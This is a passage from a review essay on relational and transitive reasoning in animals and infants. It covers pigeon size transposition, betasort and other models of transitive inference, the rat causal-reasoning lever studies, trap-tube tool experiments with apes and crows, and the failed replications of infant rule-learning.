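| Medium | Tiny, small | Small | 11 of 16 | 20.0 against −7.0 |
| Small | Medium, large | Medium | 15 of 16 | 20.0 against −7.0 |
| Small | Tiny, small | Tiny | 7 of 16 | 55.4 against 52.0 |

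Brown and colleagues conclude that the birds used a relational rule and that peak shift can't explain their choices. They assumed that peak shift predicts random choice in the second and third tests, but the last column suggests that it doesn't. If we treat the four sizes as equally spaced, which they roughly are, Spence's gradients favor the relational choice in every test. The margin is wide in the second and third tests and narrow in the others. The birds made the relational choice 26 times out of 32 where the margin is wide and 19 times out of 32 where it is narrow.

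Their statistical comparison doesn't help either, because it checks only how the 45 relational choices were distributed over the four tests, not how many there were. Sixteen birds choosing at random would produce an even distribution and fit the relational prediction just as well. A test several steps away from the training sizes would have been more informative.

### Why B and D

In the usual transitive inference test, an animal learns four pairs of arbitrary pictures or colors: A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats E. The pairs come in mixed order, and the only feedback is a reward for the right choice. Then the experimenter offers B and D together for the first time.

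The end items are uninformative because A always wins in training and E always loses. An animal that remembers only how often each item was rewarded will choose A over C, or C over E, without knowing the order. B and D each won in one pair and lost in the other, so their records are equal. The list needs at least five items, because with four, every new pair includes an end item. A list of seven, A to G, gives six informative pairs, ranging from B and D, two places apart, to B and F, four places apart.

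According to *Implicit Value Updating Explains Transitive Inference Performance* (Jensen, Muñoz and colleagues, 2015), every vertebrate species tested so far has passed tests of transitive inference. Animals also tend to do better on items farther apart in the list, so B against F is easier than B against D. This is called the symbolic distance effect. It would be surprising if animals reasoned through a chain of logical steps, since B to F takes more steps than B to D, but it is expected if each item has a position on a mental scale.

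### One value for each item

The simplest theory of such a scale is value transfer. As Allen (2006) explains, B appears in training next to A, which always wins, so B may gain some of A's value. If an item gains a fifth of the value of the winner beside it, B ends up with 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.70, C with 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.64, and D with about 0.63. B's value is then slightly higher than D's, although the animal has learned only about single items. *Transitive inference in pigeons* describes two experiments that controlled for this effect, and the results suggest that value transfer is not the birds' only basis for choosing B.

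Without such transfer, ordinary reward learning fails. Q-learning, a standard machine-learning method, gives each item an expected reward and moves it toward the outcome of each trial in which the item appears. The expected rewards of B, C and D all settle near 0.5, because each item is right in one pair and wrong in the other.

Jensen and colleagues propose a model called betasort, which stores a position and updates it even for items that aren't in view. Each item has two numbers, U for evidence that it belongs near the top and L for evidence that it belongs near the bottom. Its estimated position is U / (U + L). After a correct choice, every item keeps its position and becomes more certain. After a mistake, the model makes these changes:

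1. The item it wrongly rejected gains 1 on U, and the item it wrongly chose gains 1 on L.
2. Every absent item above the pair gains 1 on U, and every absent item below the pair gains 1 on L.
3. Any item between the two keeps its position.

Suppose the model sees B and C and wrongly chooses C. Leaving out a step that fades old memories, the update looks like this:

| Item | U, L before | Position before | U, L after | Position after |
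|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 1 | 0.80 | 5, 1 | 0.83 |
| B | 3, 2 | 0.60 | 4, 2 | 0.67 |
| C | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.50 | 2.5, 3.5 | 0.42 |
| D | 2, 3 | 0.40 | 2, 4 | 0.33 |
| E | 1, 4 | 0.20 | 1, 5 | 0.17 |

The gap between B and D grows from 0.20 to 0.33, even though D was not on the screen. To choose, the model draws a random value around each item's position and picks the item with the higher value, so distant items are easier to tell apart.

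Jensen and colleagues compared the model with three macaques, which learned a new list of seven photographs in each session and answered by moving their eyes. After 240 trials with neighboring pairs, the monkeys were still close to chance on pairs from the middle of the list, but they scored above chance on the new, wider-spaced pairs, with a distance effect from the first trial. Q-learning stayed at 50% on the informative pairs, and a version of betasort that updated only the items in view reached no more than 60%. The full model fitted the monkeys best, though it tended to do better than they did on the new pairs. It fitted 19 college students less well, because they quickly memorized the neighboring pairs in addition to learning the order.

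Massed training is a sharper test. If an animal sees only F and G for a long time, choosing F is rewarded on every correct trial, so F should become very attractive even though it is second from last. Jensen, Alkan and colleagues (2017), in *Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after massed training*, gave macaques and people such a block before they learned the full list. It did not disrupt their learning of the order, and the monkeys came to expect new pictures to beat F. Macaques also carry an order from one task to another. Jensen, Altschul and colleagues (2013), in *Transfer of a Serial Representation between Two Distinct Tasks by Rhesus Macaques*, had monkeys learn some lists by touching all the pictures in sequence and others from pairs. Each kind of training helped with the other task from the start. A stored position for each picture can explain both results, but expected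 reward explains neither.

Not every animal seems to form an ordered representation of the stimuli. Giurfa, Lee and Macri (2025) conclude in *Honey bees rely on associative stimulus strength after training* that bees trained with odors relied on reward history. Lazareva and colleagues (2004) found that hooded crows responded transitively only when the stimuli could be arranged in a line. *Transitive reasoning in the adult domestic hen in a six-term series task* reports that reward history alone could not explain some hens' choices, and suggests that strategy varies more between individuals than between species.

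### An order that nobody built in

Betasort's designers built a scale into it. In *A mathematical theory of relational generalization in transitive inference*, Lippl, Kay and colleagues (2024) asked how a general learning system could choose transitively, and found that simple arithmetic explains it.

Consider a system that gives each item a weight r and judges a pair by subtracting one weight from the other. Training asks for four results:

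r(A) − r(B) = 1, r(B) − r(C) = 1, r(C) − r(D) = 1, r(D) − r(E) = 1

The smallest weights that satisfy all four are 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. For the untrained pair of B and D, the difference is 1 − (−1) = 2, so the system chooses B by a wider margin than for any pair it trained on. Transitivity and the distance effect both follow from the subtraction. Ferrera, Lippl and colleagues (2026), in *Transitive reasoning as linear classification*, found both effects with ordinary least-squares fitting, which assumes nothing about order.

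The subtraction works only if the system represents the items separately, at least in part. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (Cheng and Lippl, 2026) uses a number α to measure how far a system represents pairs as wholes instead. At α = 0 the system has separate units for each item, and at α = 1 it has only conjunctive units for whole pairs, so it learns every training pair but can't judge a new one. A typical network with one hidden layer has an α of up to about 0.3. It judges a new pair by the difference in rank, and a trained pair by a mixture of that difference and direct memory, which resembles what the college students did.

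The scale breaks down when the order has exceptions. Suppose a system learns an order of nine items, A to I, in which D beats E and E beats F, but F beats D. A system with only ranks gives D, E and F the same rank and gets the loop wrong. One that can also memorize pairs may learn the loop, but its ranks can then run backwards through it, so that it sometimes places items from the end of the list above items from the beginning. Cheng and Lippl found mistakes of this kind in language models that they trained on such orders. Animals can learn loops, as in rock-paper-scissors, so they must have more than a scale, but memory for particular pairs is enough to explain this.

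Recurrent networks, which carry activity over from one moment to the next, can solve the task even when the two items appear one after the other. *Emergent neural dynamics and geometry for generalization in a transitive inference task* describes networks that had no transitive structure before training, yet generalized perfectly and showed effects long known in animals. Different networks found different solutions, and in a large experiment, people's behavior was inconsistent with the more intuitive class of solutions. Because different mechanisms can produce the same score, researchers need the pattern of errors to tell them apart.

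### Joining two lists

Suppose an animal learns two separate lists, A to D and E to H, and then a single new pair, in which D beats E. Everything in the first list should now beat everything in the second, so B should beat F.

This is hard for a model with one value per item. After the separate training, the values in each list are 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, so B and F are tied at 0.5. To put D above E by 1, the model could raise D to 0.5 and lower E to −0.5. But D would then rank above C, and E below F, so both lists would be out of order. To solve the problem correctly, the model has to raise all four items of the first list by 2 and lower all four of the second by 2.

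Betasort does update absent items, but based only on their positions. B and F have the same position, so they receive the same update and stay tied however often D beats E. The least-squares system finds the right answer if it refits all seven pairs together, so it has to keep or replay the old pairs.

Treichler and Van Tilburg reported in 1996 that macaques can join lists after training on the pair that links them. *An active neural mechanism for relational learning and fast knowledge reassembly* proposes how a brain might do this. The networks it describes control their own learning, and they learned to bring earlier items back into working memory while processing the current pair. Feedback about the linking pair, D and E, can then also change what the network has stored about the recalled items. The networks still represent each item by its rank and each pair by subtraction, but they also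 store which items belong together. This is a bare link of the kind that could also solve the stacking task.

### Learning rank by watching

Animals in social groups have a practical use for transitive inference, because they can avoid fights they would lose. Jensen and colleagues' 2015 article lists pinyon jays, tilapia and rhesus monkeys as species that infer rank from observation alone. In the fish experiment, which Grosenick, Clement and Fernald published in 2007, a male watched staged fights in which A beat B, B beat C, C beat D and D beat E. When he later saw B and D together, he stayed closer to D, the weaker rival. (A later section covers infants' inferences about rank.)

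A model that rates the rivals on a scale can apply to the watching fish, but value transfer and Q-learning in their usual forms can't, because the fish earned no reward from any of the rivals. The Elo system, which rates chess players, awards more points for beating a strong opponent than a weak one. B loses few points to A because A is strong, and D gains few points from E because E is weak, so B rises above D over repeated fights. Jensen, Terrace and Ferrera (2019), in *Discovering Implied Serial Order Through Model-Free and Model-Based Learning*, compared six models, including betasort and one based on Elo ratings. Those that represent an order did better in more situations, but none explained every published result.

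### What a scale leaves out

A scale of magnitudes therefore explains most of these findings: the choice of B over D, the distance effect, the resistance to massed training and the fish's judgment of its rivals. Such a scale needs only one-place predicates. These can't state an order that can always be extended, but an animal doesn't need such an order to learn a list of seven pictures. The pigeons' gains from extra training pairs and the monkeys' choice of the middle size count against Spence's gradients, but a value measured against the current display could explain the monkeys' choice and perhaps the pigeons' gains. List joining is hard to explain with the simplest scales and requires memory of which items belong together. None of the results requires an animal to represent larger-than(x, y) as a statement with two roles.

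People may also use a scale for such lists. *Asymmetric reinforcement learning facilitates human inference of transitive relations* notes that one class of theories explains human choices with a single learned value per item. So an animal that behaves as if it had a scale might also be able to represent relations, even if the task doesn't require them.

The scale offers no advantage in a task without order. In one such task, a subject learns that A1 goes with B1 and B1 goes with C1, and then has to match A1 with C1. Lazareva writes in Popular Science's *Humans and animals can both think logically* that species able to pass transitive inference tests often struggle with this task. This would be expected if their success depended on magnitudes, but the two tasks also differ in other ways, and she considers the evidence too limited to say whether they rely on the same ability.

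Another test would pair items from the two lists before the animal learns how the lists are linked. At that stage, the training doesn't determine the order of A and G. But a scale ranks any two items, and A has a weight of 1.5 while G has −0.5, so an animal that relies on a scale should confidently choose A over G, and more reliably than it chooses A over B. An animal that represents only the relations it has learned would have no reason to prefer A or G.

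## Testing animals on causes and tools

Hummel and Heaton suggest that some animals may fall between the binding-only model and the full one. They tentatively place rats with the relations-only model, because rats seem to represent a cause together with its effect. They place chimpanzees with the mapping-only model, because chimpanzees use tools but probably don't understand why the tools work. Each placement needs evidence both that the animal has one ability and that it lacks the other.

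### A tone heard and a tone produced

A doorbell ringing is good evidence of a visitor, unless you rang it yourself. Someone who only associates the sound with visitors would expect one either way. In *Causal reasoning in rats*, Blaisdell, Sawa and colleagues (2006) tested whether rats distinguish events they cause from events they only observe.

Over six days, hungry rats received 24 trials of each of three kinds. In the first, a 10-second light came before a 10-second tone. In the second, the same light came before 10 seconds of access to sugar water. In the third, a noise and sugar water came together. The researchers expected the rats to treat the light as the cause of both the tone and the sugar water, and the noise as a direct cause of the sugar water.

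They then put an unfamiliar lever in the chamber. For some rats, each press produced the tone. A rat in the next chamber heard the tone at the same moments, whatever it was doing. The researchers counted how often each rat poked its nose into the feeder while the tone played, as a sign that it expected food. They tested the noise in the same way.

The analysis included 23 of the 32 rats. Blaisdell and colleagues excluded five that had not learned to expect food after the light and lost the data from four more because of equipment failures.

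- Rats that produced the tone poked their noses into the feeder less often than rats that only heard it (F(1, 21) = 5.12, p < .05).
- For the noise, it made no difference who produced it (F < 1).
- The test of whether the lever mattered more for the tone than for the noise was right at the usual threshold (F(1, 21) = 4.31, p = .05).

Both groups of rats had learned the same association between tone and food, so association alone predicts that they would expect food equally. But a rat that represents the light as the cause of the tone could attribute a tone it produced to its own action. It would then have no reason to think that the light had come on or that food would follow. The noise had been paired directly with food, so it shouldn't matter whether the rat produced it.

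### Does pressing the lever get in the way?

A simpler explanation is that a rat at the lever is busy, so it may be slower to reach the feeder. Dwyer, Starns and Honey (2009), in *"Causal reasoning" in rats*, repeated two of the experiments and recorded lever presses during the sounds. Rats visited the feeder less in the conditions where they pressed the lever more.

Blaisdell and Waldmann (2011) reply that if pressing the lever kept rats too busy to visit the feeder, they should also have visited it less when they produced the noise, and in the original experiment they did not. They also found no reliable correlation between pressing and nose-poking within the groups that controlled the lever, in their own data or in Dwyer's. Dwyer and Burgess (2011), in *Rational Accounts of Animal Behaviour?*, answer that correlations within a group can simply reflect that some rats are more active than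 others, and that the relevant comparison is between groups.

Blaisdell and Waldmann describe further results from their laboratory, but most of them fit both explanations.

| Finding | If rats represent causes | If pressing gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Rats visit the feeder less when they produce the tone | Expected | Expected |
| This happens from the first trial | Expected | Expected |
| It comes and goes as the same rat produces the tone one day and hears it another | Expected | Expected |
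| It does not happen when a click, instead of a press, comes before the tone | Expected if rats treat their own actions as special | Expected |
| Producing the noise does not reduce visits | Expected | Not expected |

Only the last finding separates the two explanations, and Dwyer and his coauthors could not reproduce it. In their experiment, pressing the lever clearly reduced visits during the sound that came directly with food but made only a small, unreliable difference during the tone. Neither explanation predicts that pattern.

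The second experiment in the original article also gives weaker support than it first appears to. Some rats learned a chain in which the tone came before the light and the light came before food. If they took the tone to be an indirect cause of food, they should expect food as much when they produced the tone as when they only heard it. During the tone, however, pressing the lever reduced nose-poking, and the reduction did not depend reliably on what the rats had learned. The predicted difference appeared only 10 to 20 seconds after the tone ended. A rat trained on the chain should expect food then, but a rat trained with the light as a common cause should expect it during the tone, as Blaisdell and his coauthors assumed when they designed the first experiment.

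*Re-assessing causal accounts of learnt behavior in rats* (Burgess, Dwyer and Honey, 2012) reports three more experiments. Pressing a new lever reduced visits to the feeder however the rats had been trained. If the rats had already learned that the lever could produce the sound, pressing it made no difference. In the third experiment, rats trained with a common cause visited the feeder *more* when the sound followed another signal that they had learned to associate with it. A rat reasoning about causes should have visited the feeder less, because the signal already explained the sound.

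In *Causal reasoning in rats' behaviour systems*, Bowers and Timberlake (2018) proposed a third explanation. They point out that hungry rats grab and bite small protruding objects as they would prey, so pressing a lever may be part of a feeding sequence. They recorded 20 rats continuously and scored how long each kept its nose in the feeder during each 10-second period, from 0 to 100. Rats that produced the tone scored about 13 points lower than the others while it played, which replicates the original effect. But they scored about 12 points higher in the 10 seconds before the tone, as they had been at the feeder before turning to the lever.

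The rats whose lever did nothing showed the same pattern around their own presses, with a peak at the feeder, a drop and a second peak. These presses produced no tone, so the drop can't come from reasoning about what caused one. This is the best evidence against the causal explanation of the basic effect. But Bowers and Timberlake did not include the noise condition, so their study can't explain why the lever made no difference in that condition in 2006. Their model also has five adjustable parameters, which makes a close fit easier.

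They also raise a problem with the logic of the test. Hearing the tone should suggest food only if the rat doesn't know whether the light has been on. In the first experiment the light was in the chamber and visibly off, so a rat that reasoned well about causes should not have expected food in either group. In the later experiments, Blaisdell and his coauthors removed the bulb before testing the rats, which avoids the problem.

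### Would the rats need a relation?

If the original result is right, a rat must distinguish a tone it produced from one it did not, and a sound that follows the light from one that comes with food. Neither distinction clearly requires a multi-place predicate. In "I produced the tone", the actor is always the rat, so the one-place predicate produced-by-me(tone) is enough. There is only one light, so follows-the-light(tone) works for the same reason that hand-distance(glass) does.

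Blaisdell and Waldmann claim less than Hummel and Heaton's placement of their work suggests. They say that their theory describes which inferences an animal makes, not how its brain makes them, and that the results do not imply a symbolic mechanism. Other work shows how much associations can explain. In *Associative foundation of causal learning in rats*, rats learned that pressing a lever made a harmless sound, which the experimenters then paired with something unpleasant. The rats pressed less, unless the experimenters had since weakened the sound's link to the unpleasant event or made that event less unpleasant.

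Researchers would have to show that an animal treats different pairs as instances of the same relation to establish that it represents cause(x, y). Meewis, Barezzi and colleagues (2024), in *A comparative study of causal perception in Guinea baboons*, came close to this test. They used displays in which one shape appears to strike another and launch it. People see this as one shape causing the other to move, but not if there is a gap in space or time between the two movements. The baboons could tell the displays apart. Unlike human adults, they did not learn categories more easily when the categories were "causal" and "not causal".

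Monkeys can be sensitive to physical causes without representing them as relations in this sense. In *What happened?*, capuchins learned to use physical traces to find which cup held a reward, and still succeeded when the order of events was reversed. With arbitrary cues, they chose at chance. This suggests that they learn some associations better than others, but they could solve the task using only a property of one cup, such as "something has disturbed it".

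The placement of rats also assumes that they lack mapping, which none of these experiments tested. The inference from tone to light to food uses two remembered facts, but the relations-only model keeps no matches from one statement to the next. Only a simulation of the task would show whether that model behaves like the rats.

### Chimpanzees and the trap

The termite-stick simulation illustrates how an animal could use a tool by remembering a correspondence, but Hummel and Heaton did not fit it to chimpanzee data. Real termite fishing may not need mapping, because a chimpanzee that has learned "long, thin things get termites" can apply that rule to a new stick by binding alone.

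In 2000, Daniel Povinelli published a long series of experiments on what chimpanzees understand about tools. He concluded that chimpanzees, unlike humans, cannot reason about hidden forces and causal mechanisms. One of his tasks was the trap tube, which Elisabetta Visalberghi and Luca Limongelli had devised for capuchins. Food lies in a clear horizontal tube with a well in its floor. The animal pushes the food out with a stick, but loses the food if it falls into the well. Researchers then turn the tube over, so that the well is on top and harmless, or switch to a device that works the same way but looks different.

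| What the animal has learned | Harmless trap | Different-looking device with a hole |
|---|---|---|
| An affordance: "push away from the trap" | Still avoids it | Has to learn again |
| A correspondence: this part matches the old trap | Still avoids it | Succeeds only if something marks the hole as the old trap's counterpart |
| A relation: food falls into an opening beneath it | Can ignore it | Avoids the hole at once |

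Only one of Povinelli's chimpanzees learned to avoid the trap, and she kept avoiding it after he turned the tube over, which made the trap harmless. The only one of Visalberghi and Limongelli's four capuchins to succeed had done the same. Both animals seem to have learned a rule about where to push, but the test can't show that an animal fails to understand the trap. An animal loses nothing by avoiding a harmless trap, and Francisco Silva and colleagues found in 2005 that adult humans avoid one too.

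The tool itself may be part of the difficulty. In 2009, Amanda Seed and colleagues gave eight chimpanzees a version of the trap task in which they moved the food without a tool. All eight learned to avoid the trap within 40 to 100 trials. Only one then solved two further tasks that had no visual cue in common with each other. Gema Martin-Ordas and colleagues had found in 2008 that great apes could solve both a trap tube and a table with a trap in it, but success on one did not carry over to the other.

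A learned affordance explains most of this. The apes master each device separately and mostly fail to carry what they know from one device to another, which is where mapping would be useful. So Povinelli's results support the claim that chimpanzees lack a relational understanding of their tools, but the trap experiments give little reason to think they can map. The chimpanzees that passed relational matching are also hard to fit to the mapping-only model, because it has no relations to match. Binding could explain those results, as well as termite fishing, and in that case chimpanzees would belong with the binding-only model instead.

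Blaisdell and Waldmann object that tests like Povinelli's require elaborate physical knowledge, so an animal might fail them and still know the difference between a cause and a coincidence. Dwyer and Burgess call the research on tool use inconclusive because the results are inconsistent and trial and error could explain many of the successes. Bastos, Foster and colleagues still describe the evidence for causal reasoning in animals as mixed in *Do dogs rationally infer the causes of failed actions?* (2026).

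### Crows and their tools

Hummel and Heaton do not classify corvids, the family that includes crows, rooks and jays. In 2009, Alex Taylor and colleagues tested six New Caledonian crows, which make and use tools in the wild, on a tube with two traps. Three solved it. These three still avoided the trap when the researchers removed the incidental features that had accompanied success, but they failed when the tube contained both a hole and a working trap. They then solved the trap table, which the researchers regarded as the same causal problem in a different form. Taylor and colleagues concluded that the crows reason about causes by analogy.

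Transfer to the table is evidence against a rule tied to the tube. But both devices contain a hole, and a crow might have learned only that it can't drag food across one. This is an affordance of a surface, like "can be walked on", and binding can extend it to any surface with a hole.

Choosing a stick by its length is a better test of a relation, because whether a stick is long enough depends on both the stick and the distance to the food. In 2002, Jackie Chappell and Alex Kacelnik put food at different distances inside a clear pipe and offered two captive New Caledonian crows a range of sticks. Both birds chose sticks that matched the distance more often than chance predicts. A crow that had learned "long sticks get food" would always have taken a long one, and a crow relying on memory would have taken whichever stick resembled one that had worked before.

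When the researchers placed the sticks out of sight of the pipe, only the male completed the task. He usually chose a stick that was long enough but showed no preference for one that matched the distance, so he might just have favored long sticks. His and the female's earlier choices are harder to explain without some comparison. But a crow could make that comparison on an internal scale of length, as animals might do with an ordered list, without representing long-enough-for(stick, distance) as a statement it could reason with.

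Some experiments require crows to use one tool to get another. Taylor and colleagues reported in 2007 that six of seven crows first tried to use a short stick to get a longer one, which they needed to reach meat. Four got the meat on their first attempt. An affordance is enough for this, because a crow that has learned to fetch desirable things with sticks needs only to treat the long stick as desirable. In 2019, Romana Gruber and colleagues made the task harder by putting each stage out of sight of the others and adding useless tools and devices as distractors. The crows still succeeded, so they must have remembered which object was where. That requires memory for bindings, and perhaps for correspondences, but not a relation whose two arguments are free to vary.

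In the water-displacement task, based on Aesop's fable of the crow and the pitcher, a bird drops stones into a tube of water until floating food comes within reach. *Performance of Azure-winged magpies in Aesop's fable paradigm* reports that researchers have used the task with several corvids and with humans. In 2014, Sarah Jelbert and colleagues found that New Caledonian crows preferred tubes of water to tubes of sand, sinking objects to floating ones, and solid objects to hollow ones. The same birds failed when they had to take the width of the tube into account, and when stones dropped into one tube raised the water in another through a hidden connection.

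Crows that understood how stones displace water should have taken the width of the tube into account. Their failure with the hidden connection is weaker evidence, since they could not see it. Stefano Ghirlanda and Johan Lind reanalyzed the published experiments in 2017 and concluded that the birds learned by trial and error. Each useful stone brings the food a little closer, so a bird can learn which objects work during the task.

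A version of the trap table could better distinguish the three explanations if both the food and the hole varied in size. A small hole would catch a pea but not a walnut, and a large one would catch both. After training with some combinations of food and hole, a crow would face new ones. A crow that avoids all holes would needlessly detour around small holes when moving a walnut. A crow that matches each hole to the most similar one in memory could go wrong if that hole had caught a smaller food. To succeed, a crow would have to compare the food with the hole, using the relation can-fit-inside(x, y).

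## Testing infants

Infants can't follow instructions, so psychologists usually measure how long they look. After many examples of one kind, infants often look longer when a new kind appears, which shows that they noticed a difference. In 1999, Gary Marcus and colleagues used this method to argue that seven-month-olds learn abstract rules. If so, infants have part of what symbolic thought requires even before they can talk.

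### Syllables in a pattern

In each of three experiments, 16 infants listened to about two minutes of synthesized three-syllable "sentences". In the first experiment, some infants heard an ABA pattern, as in "ga ti ga", and others heard ABB, as in "ga ti ti". All then heard both patterns in new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". A light flashed while each test sentence repeated. The sentence stopped when the infant looked away from the light for two seconds, or after 15 seconds.

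| Patterns | Average looking time, same pattern as before | Average looking time, other pattern | Infants who looked longer at the other pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA and ABB | 6.3 s | 9.0 s | 15 of 16 |
| ABA and ABB, with better-controlled sounds | 5.6 s | 7.35 s | 15 of 16 |
| AAB and ABB | 6.4 s | 8.5 s | 16 of 16 |

In the first experiment, infants could have learned a sequence of sounds instead of the pattern, because "ga ti ga" and "wo fe wo" both go from a voiced consonant to an unvoiced one and back. The second experiment removed this clue by starting every training syllable with a voiced consonant. The third experiment used two patterns that both contain an immediate repetition, so infants could not tell them apart just by noticing a repetition.

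Marcus and colleagues concluded that infants learn rules about variables, such as "the first item is the same as the third". Marcus (2003) calls these algebraic rules and gives the example of adding "-ing" to any verb, as in "walking".

Marcus and colleagues also gave the task to a simple recurrent network, which learns to predict the next word from the current word and a trace of earlier ones. It failed because it adjusts its connections for each word separately, so training on "ga" and "ti" taught it nothing about "wo". They suggested that neural networks able to represent variables might learn the rules, and cited LISA as an example.

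Other researchers thought that ordinary networks could do more than this:

- McClelland and Plaut, in *Does generalization in infant learning implicate abstract algebra-like rules?*, agree that a network can generalize to a new word only if the word activates some of the units that learned during training. But they argue that this overlap doesn't have to exist in the input itself.
- Mark Seidenberg and Jeffrey Elman first trained a network to judge whether each syllable was the same as the one before. It could then learn the patterns and apply them to new syllables. Marcus objected that the training signal already contained the rule.
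- *Artificial grammar learning by infants* reports successful simulations with an auto-associator, a network that learns to reproduce its input, and argues that a perceptual explanation is simpler than algebraic rules.
- Gentner and Forbus propose that infants compare the sentences and align their structure, which needs neither algebraic rules nor a standard neural network.

Many more models followed, and *A review of computational models of basic rule learning* (Alhama and Zuidema, 2019) compares them. The replies show that one network's failure is weak evidence for algebraic rules in infants. However, a network that has already learned to detect sameness can't explain how infants come to detect it.

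### What the patterns require

All three experiments compare ABB with another pattern, and ABB is the only one of the three patterns that ends in an immediate repetition.

| Pattern | Example | Last two syllables match | First two syllables match | First and last syllables match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | wo fe wo | No | No | Yes |
| ABB | wo fe fe | Yes | No | No |
| AAB | wo wo fe | No | Yes | No |

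An infant could therefore pass every test by noticing whether a sentence ends in a repetition, which is a one-place predicate of the sentence. Marcus and colleagues acknowledged this possibility for their third experiment, but replied that infants who attended only to the last two syllables would have failed an earlier experiment by Jenny Saffran and colleagues, in which eight-month-olds learned which syllables tend to follow each other. That experiment used different materials, however, and does not show what infants attended to in the third experiment.

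Even an infant who learns the whole ABA pattern may not need a relation. The pattern can be described as first(x), second(y), third(x). This description needs no predicate for the sameness of the first and third syllables, because it binds x to both positions.

LISA used this approach to learn the identity function, f(x) = x, with mapping and copying but no multi-place predicates. For example, suppose the model has input(3) and output(3) in memory and now receives input(7). It maps 7 to 3, because both are inputs. It then copies output(3) and substitutes 7 for 3, giving output(7).

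The infants' task may be easier, because they only have to notice when a sentence breaks the pattern. Suppose a model with mapping has stored "ga ti ga" and receives "wo fe fe". It matches "wo" to "ga" and "fe" to "ti". The third syllable, "fe", should match "ga", but the model has already matched "fe" to "ti". The model could use this conflict to classify the sentence as unfamiliar. A binding-only model would not detect the conflict, because it keeps no record of its matches and each syllable fits its own position.

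This suggests that the mapping-only version of LISA could do the task without copying. It is only a prediction from the model's design, because none of Hummel and Heaton's 17 simulations modeled an experiment with infants.

### Do the results replicate?

Researchers have since repeated the experiment with tones, faces, gestures and pictures of animals. *The profile of abstract rule learning in infancy* (Rabagliati, Ferguson and Lew-Williams, 2019) combined the results of 63 experiments on 1,318 infants. The average effect, measured as the difference in looking time divided by its standard deviation, was 0.25, compared with 0.76 to 1.19 in the original experiments. Infants learned better from stimuli that mean something to them, such as speech or pictures of dogs, than from tones or abstract shapes.

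The results varied widely. Infants in some studies preferred the familiar pattern, which is evidence of learning if a preference in either direction counts, but not if the prediction was a preference for the new pattern. Rabagliati and colleagues also checked whether selective publication could have produced the overall effect. If there were no real effect, the published p-values below 0.05 should be spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, but they clustered near zero. This is evidence that at least some of the studies found a real effect, but it doesn't show that most of them did or that the effect is as large as the published average.

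Two large replications then did not find the effect. *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants* (Geambașu, Spit and colleagues, 2023) tested 96 infants in four Dutch laboratories with the original recordings and method. The infants looked for 6.52 seconds at sentences with the familiar pattern and 6.60 seconds at the others. The data were about three times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one, which is only moderate evidence against an effect. Some test sessions had technical faults, and the English-sounding syllables may have distracted Dutch infants from the pattern.

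*ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambasu and colleagues, 2026) avoided the language problem by using syllables designed to sound distinct in many languages. Thirty laboratories tested 839 infants aged 5 to 12 months, and the main analysis included 650 of them. The infants again heard ABA or ABB sentences for two minutes, then both patterns in new syllables. The data were about 30 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. At the upper end of the 95% interval, infants looked about 3% longer at the new pattern, whereas infants in the first experiment of 1999 looked about 40% longer.

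Age, exposure to several languages and the method of measuring looking made no difference. One laboratory accidentally played the training sentences for four minutes instead of two, and its infants showed no learning either. A follow-up, *Brief Report*, retested 86 of the infants six months later and found no evidence of learning at either age.

The group most like the original participants, seven-month-olds from English-speaking homes tested with the original method, also showed no effect. But this group had only 19 infants, so its result alone is weak evidence.

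These results don't show that infants can't learn the patterns. An infant can notice a difference without looking longer, and preferences for new and familiar patterns can cancel out when researchers average them. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) concludes from a decade of such projects that current methods have limitations that larger samples can't fix. But if looking times are too insensitive to reveal learning, they can't support the claim that seven-month-olds have algebraic rules, and that claim is now much weaker than textbooks suggest.

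Other evidence points to a simpler ability, noticing immediate repetition. Visser and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Judit Gervain and colleagues, in which newborns responded differently to ABB and ABC sequences but not to ABA and ABC. To learn that ABA differs from ABC, an infant has to compare syllables that are not next to each other. Future experiments should compare ABA with ABC, because an infant who notices only immediate repetitions could not tell them apart.

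### Same and different

Studies with objects test sameness more directly. In 1991, Tyrrell, Stauffer and Snowman reported that seven-month-olds who had seen one pair of identical or different toys could recognize that relation in new toys. Alissa Ferry, Susan Hespos and Dedre Gentner tried to replicate this in 2015 with 26 infants aged seven and nine months, and failed. They then showed 64 infants of the same ages four pairs instead of one. Each infant saw either only pairs of identical toys or only pairs of different toys. These infants looked longer at new pairs that showed the other relation.

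The infants did not do this if they had seen the test toys individually before the experiment. Ferry and her coauthors see this as a sign that infants learn by comparing pairs, since attention to individual objects interferes with comparing pairs. In 2018, Erin Anderson and colleagues reported that even three-month-olds could generalize after seeing two pairs in alternation, but not after seeing six different pairs. These studies used small samples and, given what happened to the syllable experiments, need large replications too.

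An infant who has seen several identical pairs may have learned only that they are uniform, a property that takes one argument, as with the ducklings that followed uniform pairs. Doumas and colleagues note that children gradually move from matching whole objects to matching roles, and Christie and Gentner found that children under four failed relational matching-to-sample unless the experimenters gave them words for the relations. This failure supports the one-argument reading, but the test also requires the child to choose between two pairs and work out what the experimenter wants, so it could underestimate what infants know.

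It is less clear whether infants represent "different" at all. If an infant sees several pairs of different toys and then looks longer at two identical ones, it may have learned that the first pairs were different. Or it may only have noticed sameness when it appeared, just as someone who has walked past 20 gray houses can notice a pink one without having thought of the others as "not pink".

To separate these possibilities, Jean-Rémy Hochmann, Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey ran experiments with 14-month-olds in 2016. They showed the infants a card, then two more, one of which matched it. The matching card always came to life for some infants, while the non-matching card did for others. Both groups learned to look at the correct card before it came to life, even with new pictures. Further tests suggested that both groups relied on sameness, the first looking toward the matching card and the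 second looking away from it.

In 2018, Hochmann, Carey and Jacques Mehler gave infants aged 7 and 12 months two rules to learn at once. A puppet appeared on one side of a screen if two syllables were the same and on the other side if they were different. Both age groups learned the rule for "same" and applied it to new syllables, but neither showed evidence of learning the rule for "different".

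This is good evidence that sameness is easier to learn, but it doesn't show that infants can't represent "different". Pairs of different syllables have nothing obvious in common, so they may be harder to learn about. Hochmann himself argued in 2022 that young infants represent both relations by placing representations of the two things side by side, as in X X or X Y, without separate symbols for "same" and "different". In this report's terms, X X binds one variable twice, which is also how LISA handled the identity function.

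### Who gives way to whom

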